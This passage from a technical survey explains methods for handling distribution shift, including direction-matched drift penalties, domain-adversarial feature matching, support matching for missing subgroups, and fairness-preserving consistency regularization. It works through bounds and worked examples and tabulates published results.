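w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v.

The drift of this solution is wᵀΣ_task w. The formula divides the weight along each eigenvector v of Σ′ by 1 + 2λμ, where μ is the eigenvalue of v. If μ is positive, the weight shrinks towards zero as λ grows. If μ is zero, the weight keeps the value it would have without the penalty.

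The coverage theorem follows from this. As λ grows, w tends to the part of v that lies in directions with no penalty. The limiting drift is zero for every v made up of deployment directions exactly when the range of Σ′ contains the range of Σ_task, that is, when the penalty covers every direction in which inputs change. If the penalty misses one of these directions, some v has a drift that stays above a fixed positive level however large λ becomes.

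For example, suppose inputs are two-dimensional and deployment changes are horizontal, with an average squared size of 1. Let v be the horizontal unit vector and let λ = 2. The developer has a total penalty of 2 to divide between the two axes.

- With all of it on the horizontal axis, the weight becomes 1/(1 + 2·2·2) = 1/9, and the drift is 1/81.
- With 1 on each axis, the weight becomes 1/(1 + 2·2·1) = 1/5, and the drift is 1/25.
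- With all of it on the vertical axis, the horizontal weight stays at 1, and so does the drift.

Raising λ to 200 brings the first two drifts below 1/100,000 and leaves the third at 1. A penalty along the diagonal alone removes half of the horizontal weight in the limit of large λ, so a quarter of the drift remains.

Rajput emphasises that, for large λ, the drift left by penalties that cover every direction differs only by a constant factor. That factor approaches 4 in the example above, but it can be much larger. With one deployment direction among 100, spreading the same total penalty evenly leaves up to 10,000 times as much drift as matching it to that direction. Exact matching is not always optimal. For a fixed total penalty and large λ, the best penalty on each direction is proportional to the cube root of that direction's contribution to drift, so a direction that contributes 1,000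 times as much should get only ten times the penalty.

### Estimating the deployment matrix

The cleanest estimate comes from pairs. If the hospitals scan the same n slides on both machines, each pair gives a difference Δᵢ, and the estimate is

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

Nobody has to diagnose the slides, because both scans of a slide must have the same label. Where pairs do not exist, Rajput suggests using other differences that resemble deployment changes, such as the effects of known image edits, or differences between successive sensor readings while the label stays constant. Using any of these assumes that deployment will change inputs in the same way.

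An unpaired deployment sample is harder to use. If the change Δ is independent of x, the covariance of the inputs at hospital B is the covariance at hospital A plus the covariance of Δ, so in principle we can recover the covariance of Δ by subtraction. But this requires both samples to have the same mix of patients. If B has more sick patients, the difference also includes the direction that separates sick from healthy, and the penalty will shrink the signal the model needs. Rajput lists estimation from unlabelled data as an open problem.

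*Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026), another single-author preprint, reports a related failure. The task was to predict carbon monoxide levels in an Italian city from gas sensors and weather readings. When Landers estimated the drift directions from all the inputs, penalising them lowered the deployment error in only 4 of 10 runs. When he used only the sensors and first removed the direction that best predicted carbon monoxide in training, the error fell in 9 of 10 runs.

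Sampling noise also causes error. In *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, Rajput (2026) compares the likely error ε in the estimated matrix with the gap γ between the smallest eigenvalue kept and the largest one left out. For a linear model whose v lies in the true directions, the extra drift from using estimated directions is at most proportional to τ² when τ = ε/γ is below ½. With many pairs, ε falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of pairs cuts this bound to about a quarter. If the gap is close to zero, the data don't determine which directions to keep.

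*The Matching Principle* reports a failure on Office-31, a dataset of photographs of office objects. The test moved from Amazon product pictures to DSLR photographs, using features from a standard image network. The eigenvalues on either side of the cut were almost equal, and matching lowered the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 67.2% to 64.5%. The later preprint used differences between images of the same class in the two domains, and matching then did better than applying no correction in three of four settings. The failure therefore depends on the estimate and the classifier as well as the dataset.

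Rajput proposes matching when τ is small, spreading the penalty evenly when τ is large, and blending the two in between, with thresholds tuned on development data. On real features with up to 784 dimensions, the theoretical value of ε was so large that the rule would never have used matching, so Rajput substituted a smaller estimate without a guarantee. In a test of recognising human activities from motion sensors, always removing the estimated directions did worse than leaving the features alone in all six settings, because the directions also carried information about the activity. With rotated pictures of clothing, removing them helped in all six settings.

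### Results in seven domains

*The Matching Principle* compares networks trained on the task loss alone with networks that also had a penalty, across seven kinds of change. The table gives the main results and two tests in which penalties did worse. "Matched" includes penalties built from rough stand-ins for Σ_task. A dash means Rajput reports no separate result, and an asterisk marks measures where lower is better.

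| Kind of change | Task and measure | No penalty | Even | Matched | Wrong axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known directions | Clothing images with noise in 16 directions, accuracy % | 39.9 | 65.5 | 75.8 | 44.1 |
| Sensor noise | Corrupted ImageNet photographs, accuracy % | 82.9 | 87.2 | – | – |
| Sensor noise | Chest X-rays, accuracy under the worst shift % | 62.5 | 69.2 | – | – |
| Lighting and colour | Human pose, clean images, keypoints found % | 47.4 | 51.6 | 53.0 | – |
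| Lighting and colour | Human pose, heavy occlusion, keypoints found % | 34.0 | 28.0 | 33.5 | – |
| Lighting and colour | Depth from images, relative error* | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.211 |
| New visual domain | Photographs to sketches, accuracy % | 38.8 | 39.3 | 42.2 | – |
| New visual domain | Video game to real streets, overlap on five rare classes % | 21.3 | 19.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Changed components | Molecules with displaced atoms, error* | 52.1 | 41.5 | – | – |
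| Changed components | Duplicate code after renaming, share of accuracy kept | 0.830 | – | 0.938 | 0.738 |
| Change over time | Speech recognition, word error %* | 23.3 | – | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| Change over time | Activity from motion sensors, hardest test, accuracy % | 27.9 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Attacks | Small photographs with random noise, accuracy % | 50.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 | – |
| Attacks | Small photographs under attack, accuracy % | 22.2 | 20.3 | 16.6 | – |

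On each of Rajput's 15 primary measures, a penalty beat the baseline, but it was not the same penalty throughout, so the count does not test any single penalty. If the results were independent coin tosses, the two-sided probability of all 15 going the same way would be about 0.00006. However, several measures share a dataset, so the results are not independent. Rajput presents the count only as a sign of consistent direction. It excludes the Office-31 loss, the occlusion test and the attack test.

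In several rows the penalty may not explain the gain. In speech recognition, a second run with ordinary training on the same data had a word error of 13.9%, lower than with any penalty. On chest X-rays, the same recipe without the feature penalty reached 66.9%, achieving about two thirds of the improvement. Virtual adversarial training, an older method that penalises changes in output under small perturbations chosen to have a large effect, reached 81.7% there. The ImageNet run with a penalty also trained 20% longer than its baseline.

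The evidence that direction matters is mixed. The results in the first row of the table follow the order in the theory, but in that experiment Rajput removed the chosen directions outright instead of penalising them, and the matched version used the true noise directions. Estimating those directions from samples worked almost as well, with 76.2% accuracy against a baseline of 45.6%. With an ordinary penalty at λ = 2, accuracy was 64.6% for the matched penalty, 61.6% for the even penalty, 61.8% for the wrong-axis penalty and 44.0% for no penalty. The wrong-axis penalty also cut drift along the true axis to about a fifth of the baseline, slightly more than the matched penalty did. In the linear model, it would have had no effect on that drift.

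The code experiment is the clearest evidence that a penalty's direction matters in a trained network. Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, so the developer knows which parts of the input to penalise. Penalising those parts helped a great deal and penalising the informative parts did harm, although this result comes from a single run. The order was reversed in a small pilot with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, where a matched penalty on stylistic differences reduced sycophantic answers from 38.5% to 13.5% and an even penalty reduced them to 5.8%.

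### Is an even penalty a safe default?

Rajput recommends an even penalty when the deployment directions are unknown. This penalty covers every direction, and in the linear model it lowers drift at any λ above zero, provided there was some drift without it. But low drift does not make a model useful, since a model that gives every input the same output has no drift.

In the linear model, an even penalty only rescales the weights. With the numbers used earlier, w = v/5. A classifier that answers yes when w·x is positive gives the same answers as before, so its accuracy is unchanged on every deployment set, even though its drift has fallen by 96%. Rajput notes that an encoder can shrink its features while the next layer enlarges them, which changes the measured drift without changing the predictions. This can't happen under the linear theorem's assumptions, because the next layer is fixed.

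In ordinary linear regression, a penalty applied equally to all weights still shrinks them most in the directions where the training inputs vary least. This helps if inputs change at deployment in directions that hardly varied in training, and it hurts if those directions contain a weak but useful signal.

To count the lost signal, suppose v still has a horizontal weight of 1 but also has a vertical weight of 1 that carries the signal. The score in Rajput's second preprint is the share of drift remaining plus the share of signal lost, so lower is better. If we measure signal by the vertical weight, the score is 1 with no penalty, 0.01 with a penalty on the true axis, 1/25 + 4/5 = 0.84 with an even penalty, and 1.89 with a penalty on the wrong axis. No choice of λ brings the even penalty's score below 0.75. In the preprint's simulations, the even penalty had the worst score in all nine settings,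 between 0.75 and 0.78. Penalising with the full estimated matrix, which Rajput treats as the naive approach, scored between 0.28 and 0.44.

Landers found a similar drawback on real data. The task was to identify five gases using 128 input features from 16 sensors that aged over three years. Training used the earliest measurements, and the final test used the latest. Landers estimated four drift directions before deployment, using labelled calibration data.

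| Penalty | Accuracy, averaged over gases | Cross-entropy | Variance of cross-entropy between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Four drift directions | 68.0% | 1.24 | 0.34 |
| Even | 50.3% | 1.27 | 0.02 |

The model trained with the even penalty had the most stable performance but the lowest accuracy, so a developer who looked only at stability would have chosen it. Its cross-entropy was still lower than with no penalty, which can happen when a model makes more mistakes but is less confident in them. The comparison puts the even penalty at a disadvantage, because it had the same weight in each of the 128 directions, so its total weight was 32 times as large.

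Rajput attributes the even penalty's poor result on occluded people to the type of change. Covering part of an image removes content, whereas the theory assumes a change added independently of the input. That may be right, but it weakens the case for using the even penalty by default, because a developer who does not know how inputs will change may not know whether the change will be additive either.

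A weak even penalty is easier to defend as a supplement to a directional one, because it satisfies the coverage condition when the estimated directions are incomplete and removes little signal. In one of Landers's gas-sensor models, the penalty weight on the other 124 directions was a thousandth of the weight on the four drift directions. Accuracy was 66.0%, two points lower than when only the four directions were penalised, but cross-entropy fell to 0.99 and its variance to 0.18, and both improved in all ten runs.

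## Matching features when training lacks whole subgroups

Rajput's penalties require the developer to estimate how inputs change between training and deployment, but feature matching does not. It uses an unlabelled deployment sample to make the features of the training and deployment populations alike, in the hope that a classifier trained on the first will also work on the second. This can fail badly if the classes occur in different proportions in the two populations, or if the training data lack some combination of class and subgroup.

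### Three ways to match features

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, has three parts. An encoder g turns an input into features, a classifier h predicts the label from the features, and a discriminator D predicts whether the features came from the training data or the deployment sample. With training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and deployment inputs u₁, …, uₘ, the objective is

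min over g and h, max over D, of

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ [ (1/n) Σᵢ log D(g(xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ log(1 − D(g(uⱼ))) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. D(z) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that features z came from the training data, so the bracket is high when the discriminator identifies origins correctly. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the bracket and the encoder to lower it. If both populations have the same distribution of features, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and the bracket equals −2 log 2, or about −1.39. No encoder can get it lower against the best discriminator. In practice, a layer between the encoder and the discriminator passes features forward unchanged and reverses the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so one pass can train all three networks.

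Two other methods replace the discriminator with a formula. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of training examples, plus the average between pairs of deployment examples, minus twice the average between a training example and a deployment example. If k is the dot product, this equals the squared distance between the mean feature vectors of the two samples. If k is Gaussian, MMD is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical. Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises the squared differences between corresponding entries of the training and deployment feature covariance matrices.

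These formulas can miss different kinds of shift. Suppose a feature takes two equally likely values, which are −1 and 1 in training. If they are −2 and 2 in deployment, the means agree and the dot-product version of MMD is zero, but the variances are 1 and 4, so CORAL is positive. If they are 4 and 6, the variance is still 1 and CORAL is zero, although the two populations do not overlap.

### The bound behind the method

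The usual justification is another bound by Ben-David and colleagues, from 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it before showing where it stops helping. Take a class of yes-or-no classifiers. Let f* be the one with the lowest sum of training and deployment risks, and let J be that sum. For any two classifiers in the class, we can compare how often they disagree with each other in training and in deployment. Let Δ be the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. Then every classifier f in the class satisfies

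R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + Δ + J,

where P is the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. In deployment, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where f and f* disagree. They disagree at most Δ more often in deployment than in training. In training they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most R(f, P) + R(f*, P). When we estimate the training risk and Δ from n examples of each population, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ if we add a term of order √((v log n + log(1/δ))/n), where v measures how rich the class of classifiers is.

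An unlabelled deployment sample is enough to estimate Δ but not J. Δ can be estimated this way because disagreement does not depend on the true labels. If we apply the bound to features instead of raw inputs, the training loss lowers the first term and feature matching lowers the second. Nothing in the objective lowers J, and changing the encoder can raise it.

### Matched features with the wrong labels

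Zhao and colleagues use an example on the number line to show how far J can rise. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 only between −½ and 1½ labels every input correctly, so J is zero.

If the encoder now adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one, both populations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their features match perfectly. But examples with label 1 are in the upper half in training and the lower half in deployment. At any point, a classifier is right in one population and wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 100%. A classifier with no training errors is therefore wrong on every deployment example. The shift was a pure covariate shift on the original inputs, because a single rule labelled both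 populations, but no single rule does so on the features.

Matching features can fail even when class proportions are equal, as they are here, with half the examples positive in each population. When the proportions differ, perfect matching guarantees errors in at least one population. Suppose that 50% of training cases and 90% of deployment cases are positive. If the features match perfectly, a classifier that uses them predicts "positive" for the same share q of cases in both populations. Its error rate is at least |0.5 − q| in training and at least |0.9 − q| in deployment, so the two sum to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier with no training errors has q = 0.5 and is therefore wrong on at least 40% of deployment cases, whereas a model that always predicted "positive" would be wrong on only 10%.

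If matching is imperfect and the shares of positive predictions differ by t points, the errors must sum to at least 40 − t points, so closer matching raises the minimum error. Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, using the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. For proportions of 50% and 90%, their lower bound on the summed errors is only about 7 points, and they acknowledge that the bound is not always tight. The theorem holds for any algorithm that matches features, including one with a separate encoder for each population.

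*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms that match features and minimise training error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ between training and deployment. The alternative is to match features within each class, which is harder when the deployment sample has no labels.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on images of digits from MNIST and USPS, which contain handwriting, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. In four pairings of a training and a deployment dataset, deployment accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while training accuracy kept rising. The fall is consistent with the theory, because the ten digits occur in different proportions in the three datasets. It is also consistent with an encoder that matches some digits to the wrong ones, as in the number-line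 example, and these runs do not distinguish between the two explanations. A developer without deployment labels would not know when to stop training.

### Matching which combinations occur

Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*, study labelled training sets that lack at least one combination of class and subgroup. The unlabelled deployment set contains every combination. Such gaps occur in medical data, for instance because clinical trials often exclude pregnant women.

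In the main example, the digits are again 2s and 4s in purple and green. The training set has purple 2s, green 2s and green 4s, but no purple 4s. This is easier than having only purple 2s and green 4s, because the green digits give some evidence that shape matters. But a network can reach zero training loss by classifying every purple digit as a 2 and using shape only for the green ones, in which case it will misclassify every purple 4.

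Using only the training data to remove colour from the features does not solve the problem, because every purple training digit is a 2. Features that identify the digit therefore also carry information about its colour, and an encoder that removed all traces of colour would lose some information about the digit.

Kehrenberg and colleagues instead match supports. The support of a distribution is the set of things that can occur in it, however often they occur. Their method draws small sets of examples, called bags, according to fixed rules:

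- A deployment bag contains every combination of digit and colour equally often.
- A training bag contains each digit equally often, and each available colour equally often within a digit. More examples of the same digit fill the place of a missing combination.

For every four images, a deployment bag therefore has one purple 2, one green 2, one purple 4 and one green 4. A training bag has one purple 2, one green 2 and two green 4s. Write P2, G2, P4 and G4 for the distributions of features in the four combinations, and assume that images of the same combination look alike in both datasets. The average features then match when

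P2 + G2 + P4 + G4 = P2 + G2 + G4 + G4,

and cancelling leaves P4 = G4. The encoder has to give purple 4s the same features as green 4s, so a classifier that recognises green 4s will also recognise purple ones. If purple 2s filled the gap instead, the equation would give P4 = P2, and the encoder would erase the difference between the two purple digits. Because the digits are equally common in both kinds of bag, the 40-point problem does not arise.

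Balancing the training bags is easy because Kehrenberg and colleagues assume that the training set records both class and subgroup. For the deployment set, the developer specifies the number of class-subgroup combinations, and a clustering algorithm guided by the labelled training examples sorts the images into that many clusters. Each bag draws equally from every cluster. The developer doesn't need to know which combination each cluster represents, but does need to specify the right number. When the researchers asked for six or eight clusters instead of four, the algorithm mainly split up images from the combination missing from the training set. These images took up too much of each deployment bag, and performance fell.

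### Why the discriminator looks at whole bags

The discriminator in DANN classifies one example at a time. In support matching, the discriminator receives the features of a whole bag of images and predicts which dataset the bag came from. An attention layer gives each image a weight that depends on the rest of the bag and averages the features with those weights, so the order of the images has no effect. If training has no purple 4s, a single green 4 could still come from either dataset, but a bag without purple 4s must come from training. The trained discriminators gave the highest weights to the missing combination.

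The encoder also has a separate output for colour, and a decoder reconstructs each image from both that output and the main features. The encoder can therefore drop colour from the main features while the decoder can still reconstruct the image.

In theory, a discriminator that sees single images from balanced bags could lead to the same solution, but in practice it did not. On the coloured digits, median accuracy on the worse colour was then barely above ERM's, and results varied much more between runs.

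The method is less reliable when training contains no purple digits. A training bag then consists of two green 2s and two green 4s, and the matching equation reduces to P2 + P4 = G2 + G4. Pairing each purple digit with the same green digit solves this equation, but so does pairing purple 2s with green 4s and purple 4s with green 2s, which makes every purple prediction wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues rely on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions, and acknowledge that the data cannot rule out the wrong pairing. Over 30 runs the median accuracy was still high, but the spread was much wider, and the reconstructed images suggest that the worst runs had found the wrong pairing.

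### Accuracy, fairness and the cost of imperfect clusters

Kehrenberg and colleagues tested three versions of support matching. One balanced the deployment bags by clustering, one drew from the deployment set without balancing, and one balanced the bags using the true classes and subgroups. The third version would not be available in practice, but it shows what perfect clustering could achieve. The fullest results are in the revised paper, *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024).

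On the coloured digits, ERM classified 51.1% of images correctly in the colour where it did worse. This measure averages over both digits, so a model that gets every purple 4 wrong can still score about 50%. Group DRO and learning from failure, two methods designed to improve performance on difficult groups, did no better. Support matching reached 95.0% without balancing, 98.5% with clustering and 99.4% with ideal balancing. The clusters were 96% accurate on average, even though purple 4s made up about 9% of the deployment set.

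The task on CelebA was to predict whether a celebrity is smiling, with gender as the subgroup. The researchers removed each of the four combinations of gender and smiling from training in turn. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the gender on which the model did worse, averaged over five runs. The number in parentheses is the lower of the two genders' rates divided by the higher, using true positive rates when the missing group is smiling and true negative rates when it is not. Equalised odds requires both ratios to be 1.

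| Missing from training | ERM | Group DRO | Support matching, no balancing | Support matching, clustering | Support matching, ideal balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 77.1 (0.67) | 84.8 (0.84) | 88.3 (0.90) | 84.8 (0.85) | 90.7 (0.98) |
| Smiling men | 78.0 (0.51) | 82.8 (0.66) | 86.9 (0.76) | 86.3 (0.77) | 90.2 (0.88) |
| Non-smiling women | 73.2 (0.47) | 80.8 (0.66) | 85.4 (0.76) | 88.2 (0.86) | 90.8 (0.94) |
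| Non-smiling men | 68.7 (0.53) | 75.4 (0.67) | 80.0 (0.74) | 79.8 (0.75) | 89.0 (0.93) |

Accuracy with clustering was 2.6 to 9.2 points lower than with ideal balancing, and clustering beat no balancing in only one of the four cases. The algorithm put only about 60% of images from the missing combination in the right cluster. The deployment set was also fairly balanced already, with each of its four combinations making up between 17% and 32% of the images, so random draws already gave reasonable bags. The matching step itself seems to work well, since with ideal balancing it came within two points of group DRO trained on all the deployment labels.

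GEORGE, which also uses clusters, was less stable. The version tested here labels the deployment images by clustering and then trains a classifier on those labels. In three of the four cases, one run in five was no better than chance. A clustering error gives GEORGE a wrong training label, whereas in support matching it only changes the mix in a bag.

The same experiments show how demographic parity can mislead. When training lacked smiling women, group DRO predicted "smiling" almost equally often for both genders; the ratio between the two rates was 0.99. The ratio was 0.83 for support matching with ideal balancing and 0.77 for group DRO with all deployment labels. In the deployment set, 54% of women and 40% of men were smiling, so a perfect classifier would have a ratio of about 0.74. Group DRO's ratio of 0.99 arose partly because it failed to recognise smiling women.

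Results on larger and noisier data are less clear. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass or water, which makes 360 combinations. Worst-group accuracy was 44% for ERM and 48% for support matching, with or without ideal balancing. Overall accuracy was about 87% for all three. The gain is uncertain because there were only five runs, with standard deviations of two to four points. Balancing probably made no difference because the researchers set aside the same number of deployment images for each combination. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well clustering would work with hundreds of unevenly sized groups.

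On US census records, with no employed people with a disability in the training data, the revised paper tested only the version with ideal balancing. The 2022 preprint used clustering on another set of census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 when the training data has no high-earning women. The clusters were about 70% accurate. Clustering still improved overall accuracy compared with no balancing, but results varied widely between runs for every method, including the baselines.

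Choosing settings such as λ is also difficult without labels for the missing combination. Kehrenberg and colleagues used the reconstruction loss and how well a discriminator could still tell the two datasets apart to choose them. This is a fairer test of practical use than tuning on deployment labels, although it required an extensive search.

### Using a few labels to choose a classifier

Diversify and Disambiguate, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains several output heads and uses a few deployment labels to choose which one to keep. To make the heads differ, its regulariser penalises the mutual information between their predictions on the deployment sample. Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reduces uncertainty about another's.

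In the original digits example, training contains only purple 2s and green 4s, while all four combinations are equally common in deployment. Two heads that both use shape always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If one uses shape and the other uses colour, their predictions are independent and their mutual information is 0, so the regulariser favours the second pair.

When training also includes green 2s, both heads must classify purple 2s, green 2s and green 4s correctly, so they can disagree only on purple 4s. If one head uses shape and the other calls every purple digit a 2, their mutual information is 0.31 bits. This is lower than for two identical heads, but the mutual information cannot reach zero while both heads fit the training data. With a large λ, the regulariser could therefore cause a head to make training errors.

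With perfect heads, labelling one image on which they disagree is enough to choose between them. If one head is right on 90% of deployment images and the other on 50%, and their errors are independent, the better head is right in 90% of their disagreements. Choosing by one such label therefore picks the better head with 90% probability, and choosing by a majority of three picks it with about 97%.

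Lee and colleagues' method does not require subgroup labels, a count of the combinations or balanced bags, but one of the heads must use the right rule, which may not happen if there are more spurious features than heads. The deployment sample must also contain examples on which the rules differ, and someone must be able to label some of them.

Support matching requires no deployment labels, but the developer has to know each training example's subgroup and the number of combinations, and the clustering must find the combination missing from training. The method also assumes that a given combination looks the same in both datasets. If hospital B's scanner makes every image brighter, the terms for the shared combinations no longer cancel in the matching equation. The encoder then also has to remove the scanner's effect, and matching the overall features may line up the wrong groups. DANN,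 MMD and CORAL need neither subgroup labels nor clusters, but they depend on class proportions being similar in both datasets, and even then they can line up the wrong classes.

Kehrenberg and colleagues did not compare support matching with Diversify and Disambiguate, so there is no direct test of which works better on their datasets. When an entire subgroup is missing from training, though, a few labels can distinguish the right pairing of purple and green digits from the wrong one, which support matching cannot do from the deployment images alone. The labels would also let a developer detect and discard a failed run of support matching.

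Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, replace the deployment sample with a written description, such as "night-time driving in snow". CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, converts the description into a vector in the space it uses for images. During training, their method moves the centre of each batch of image features to that vector and finds the directions in which the shifted features are strongest. It then projects the original features onto those directions and blends the result with the originals. They report better image classification and object detection than earlier methods that also train on a single domain. A description can convey a change in appearance, such as snow or darkness, when no images are available. But it supplies no examples of a missing combination, so nothing in this training would force purple 4s to have the same features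 as green ones.

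## Keeping a classifier fair in a new population

Support matching narrowed the gap between men and women on CelebA, but its objective does not measure fairness. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) include fairness in the training loss because they want a classifier that is both accurate and fair in deployment. Each training example has an input, a label and a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. The deployment sample has inputs and sensitive attributes but no labels.

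They measure unfairness in two ways. The first is the equalised-odds gap, which is the average of the differences in true positive rate and true negative rate between the two values of the attribute. The second is the variance of accuracy across four groups, where a group is everyone with the same label and the same attribute value. A model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalised odds but has high variance, because it is right about everyone in two groups and wrong about everyone in the other two.

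### How a fair model becomes unfair

An and colleagues treat each input as the product of several factors: the label, the sensitive attribute, and nuisance factors such as the scanner a hospital uses. They assume that the same factors always produce the same kinds of input, and that only the frequencies of the factors change. Suppose a model has no equalised-odds gap on images from an old scanner and a 20-point gap on images from a new one. If the old scanner produces 90% of training images but only 10% of deployment images, the overall gap rises from 2 points in training to 18 in deployment.

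A model can also have a gap of zero in training because two opposite gaps cancel. If the model favours group A by 10 points on the old scanner and group B by 10 points on the new one, and training uses both equally, the overall gap is zero. At a hospital that takes 90% of its images on the old scanner, the gap is 8 points in favour of group A. To prevent this, An and colleagues require fairness separately for every value of the nuisance factor. They prove that such a model stays fair under subpopulation shift if the factors are independent. Under domain shift, nobody can check the requirement for values missing from training.

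To test this, they used computer-generated images of objects. The task was to tell cubes from cylinders, the sensitive attribute was colour (red or yellow), and the nuisance factor was size, with eight values. They trained a fair model without deployment data using Laftr, which works like DANN except that its discriminator is trained to predict the sensitive attribute.

| Shift | Training | Deployment | Laftr in deployment |
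|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation: sizes | 69% in the three smallest sizes | 69% in the three largest sizes | Accurate and fair |
| Subpopulation: colours | 80% of cubes yellow | 80% of cubes red | Accurate and fair |
| Domain | Two smallest sizes only | All eight sizes equally | Inaccurate and unfair |
| Hybrid | Two smallest sizes, 80% of cubes yellow | All eight sizes, 80% of cubes red | Inaccurate and unfair |

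The colour shift was an easy test because it could not change the true value of either fairness measure. Both measures compare accuracy within groups of the same shape and colour, and the shift changed only how common each group was.

Under domain and hybrid shift, adding DANN to Laftr did not help. Training the model to give the same answer when an image was cropped or padded did raise accuracy, but it could introduce bias between groups. An and colleagues' own method transferred both accuracy and fairness. However, cropping and padding change the apparent size of an object, which is what differed between the two populations. A developer who does not know what will change cannot match the transformations to the shift so well.

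### Teacher, student and pseudo-label

The method builds on *FixMatch* (2020), which combines consistency regularisation with pseudo-labels. It involves two copies of the model, a teacher that supplies labels and a student that learns from them. In An and colleagues' version, the teacher is the student from the end of the previous pass through the data. Each unlabelled image goes through three steps:

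1. The teacher classifies a weakly transformed version, for example one with a slight crop or a flip.
2. If the teacher's highest class probability is at least a threshold τ, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image has no effect on this step of training.
3. The student classifies a strongly transformed version, for example one with a rotation and a change of sharpness, and its loss is the cross-entropy against the pseudo-label.

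Suppose τ is 0.95 and the teacher gives "woman" a probability of 0.97. If the student gives "woman" only 0.60 on the rotated photograph, the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51, and training raises that probability. If the teacher had given "woman" 0.90, the loss would be zero.

As with the recoloured digits, the new information comes from the person who chose the transformations, knowing that a rotated photograph of a woman still shows a woman.

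### How labels spread within a group

A classifier is inconsistent on an input if some allowed transformation changes its answer. Call two inputs neighbours if they belong to the same group and allowed transformations can turn them into the same, or nearly the same, input. An and colleagues' intra-group expansion assumption says that if a subset makes up at most a share α of its group, its neighbours must make up at least c times the subset's share, or the whole group. For instance, a small set of photographs of Black women must have many neighbours among other photographs of Black women.

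A short argument shows why consistency then limits errors. Let R be the share of the group on which the classifier is inconsistent, and let v be the share on which it is consistent but wrong. Take any neighbour of a consistently wrong input. If the classifier is also consistent on the neighbour, it gives both the same answer, and since both have the same true label, it is wrong on both. All the neighbours therefore lie in the v share or the R share. If v is at most α and c is at most 1/α, expansion gives

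cv ≤ v + R, and so v ≤ R/(c − 1).

With c = 5 and R = 2%, the classifier is consistently wrong on at most 0.5% of the group, and its total error is at most 2.5%.

The argument does not cover large errors, because a classifier that is wrong on an entire group is still consistent. An and colleagues therefore also require a teacher that is wrong on less than a third of every group before training starts.

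Earlier theories of self-training assumed expansion across a whole class, so transformations would have to link photographs of women of all races, which rotating and cropping may not do. Assuming expansion only within each group is more realistic, but then labels cannot spread between groups. If the teacher is mostly wrong about Black women, its good predictions for white women cannot correct those errors.

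### A bound on the equalised-odds gap

An and colleagues' theorem concerns a student that minimises the worst group's inconsistency while staying close to the teacher. It bounds the student's equalised-odds gap:

gap ≤ (2/(c − 1)) · (γ + μ + c·R_max)

- c is the expansion factor, capped at 1/α. It must be greater than 3.
- γ is the largest difference between the teacher's error rates in any two groups.
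- μ is the largest share of any group on which the student may disagree with the teacher. It must not exceed the teacher's error rate in any group.
- R_max is the largest share of any group on which the student is inconsistent.

With c = 5, γ = 0.02, μ = 0.05 and R_max = 0.02, the bound is ½ × (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. Each further percentage point of inconsistency in the worst group adds 2.5 points to the bound. Because the bound depends on the worst group, lowering only the average inconsistency may leave it unchanged.

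The bound is loose. In this example, the teacher's error rates differ by at most 2 points between groups, so its equalised-odds gap is at most 2 points, and the theorem does not guarantee that the student is any fairer than the teacher. The bound also applies to an equal mixture of training and deployment data, so if the gap is zero in training, the gap in deployment can be twice the gap in the mixture, or up to 17 points here. Checking the conditions on the teacher would require deployment labels. The theorem is more useful as a reason to balance consistency across groups than as a guarantee that a particular model is fair.

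### Balancing the groups

The training loss has three parts: the ordinary classification loss on labelled data, a fairness loss from Laftr or a similar method, and a consistency loss on unlabelled images from both populations. An and colleagues compute the consistency loss separately for each group, using the recorded attribute and the pseudo-label to assign each image to a group. They weight each group in inverse proportion to its number of confident pseudo-labels.

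Suppose two groups have 1,000 images each, and the teacher is confident about 800 images in the first and 200 in the second. With ordinary consistency regularisation, four times as many images from the first group affect training. The new weights are 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Since 0.2 × 800 = 0.8 × 200, the groups have equal influence if their average loss on confident images is the same.

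The method is meant to give more weight to groups with more errors, but without deployment labels it must use low confidence as a proxy for errors. If the teacher's predictions for a group are wrong but high-confidence, that group gets a low weight. A wrong pseudo-label also puts an image in the wrong group.

### Faces from a different source

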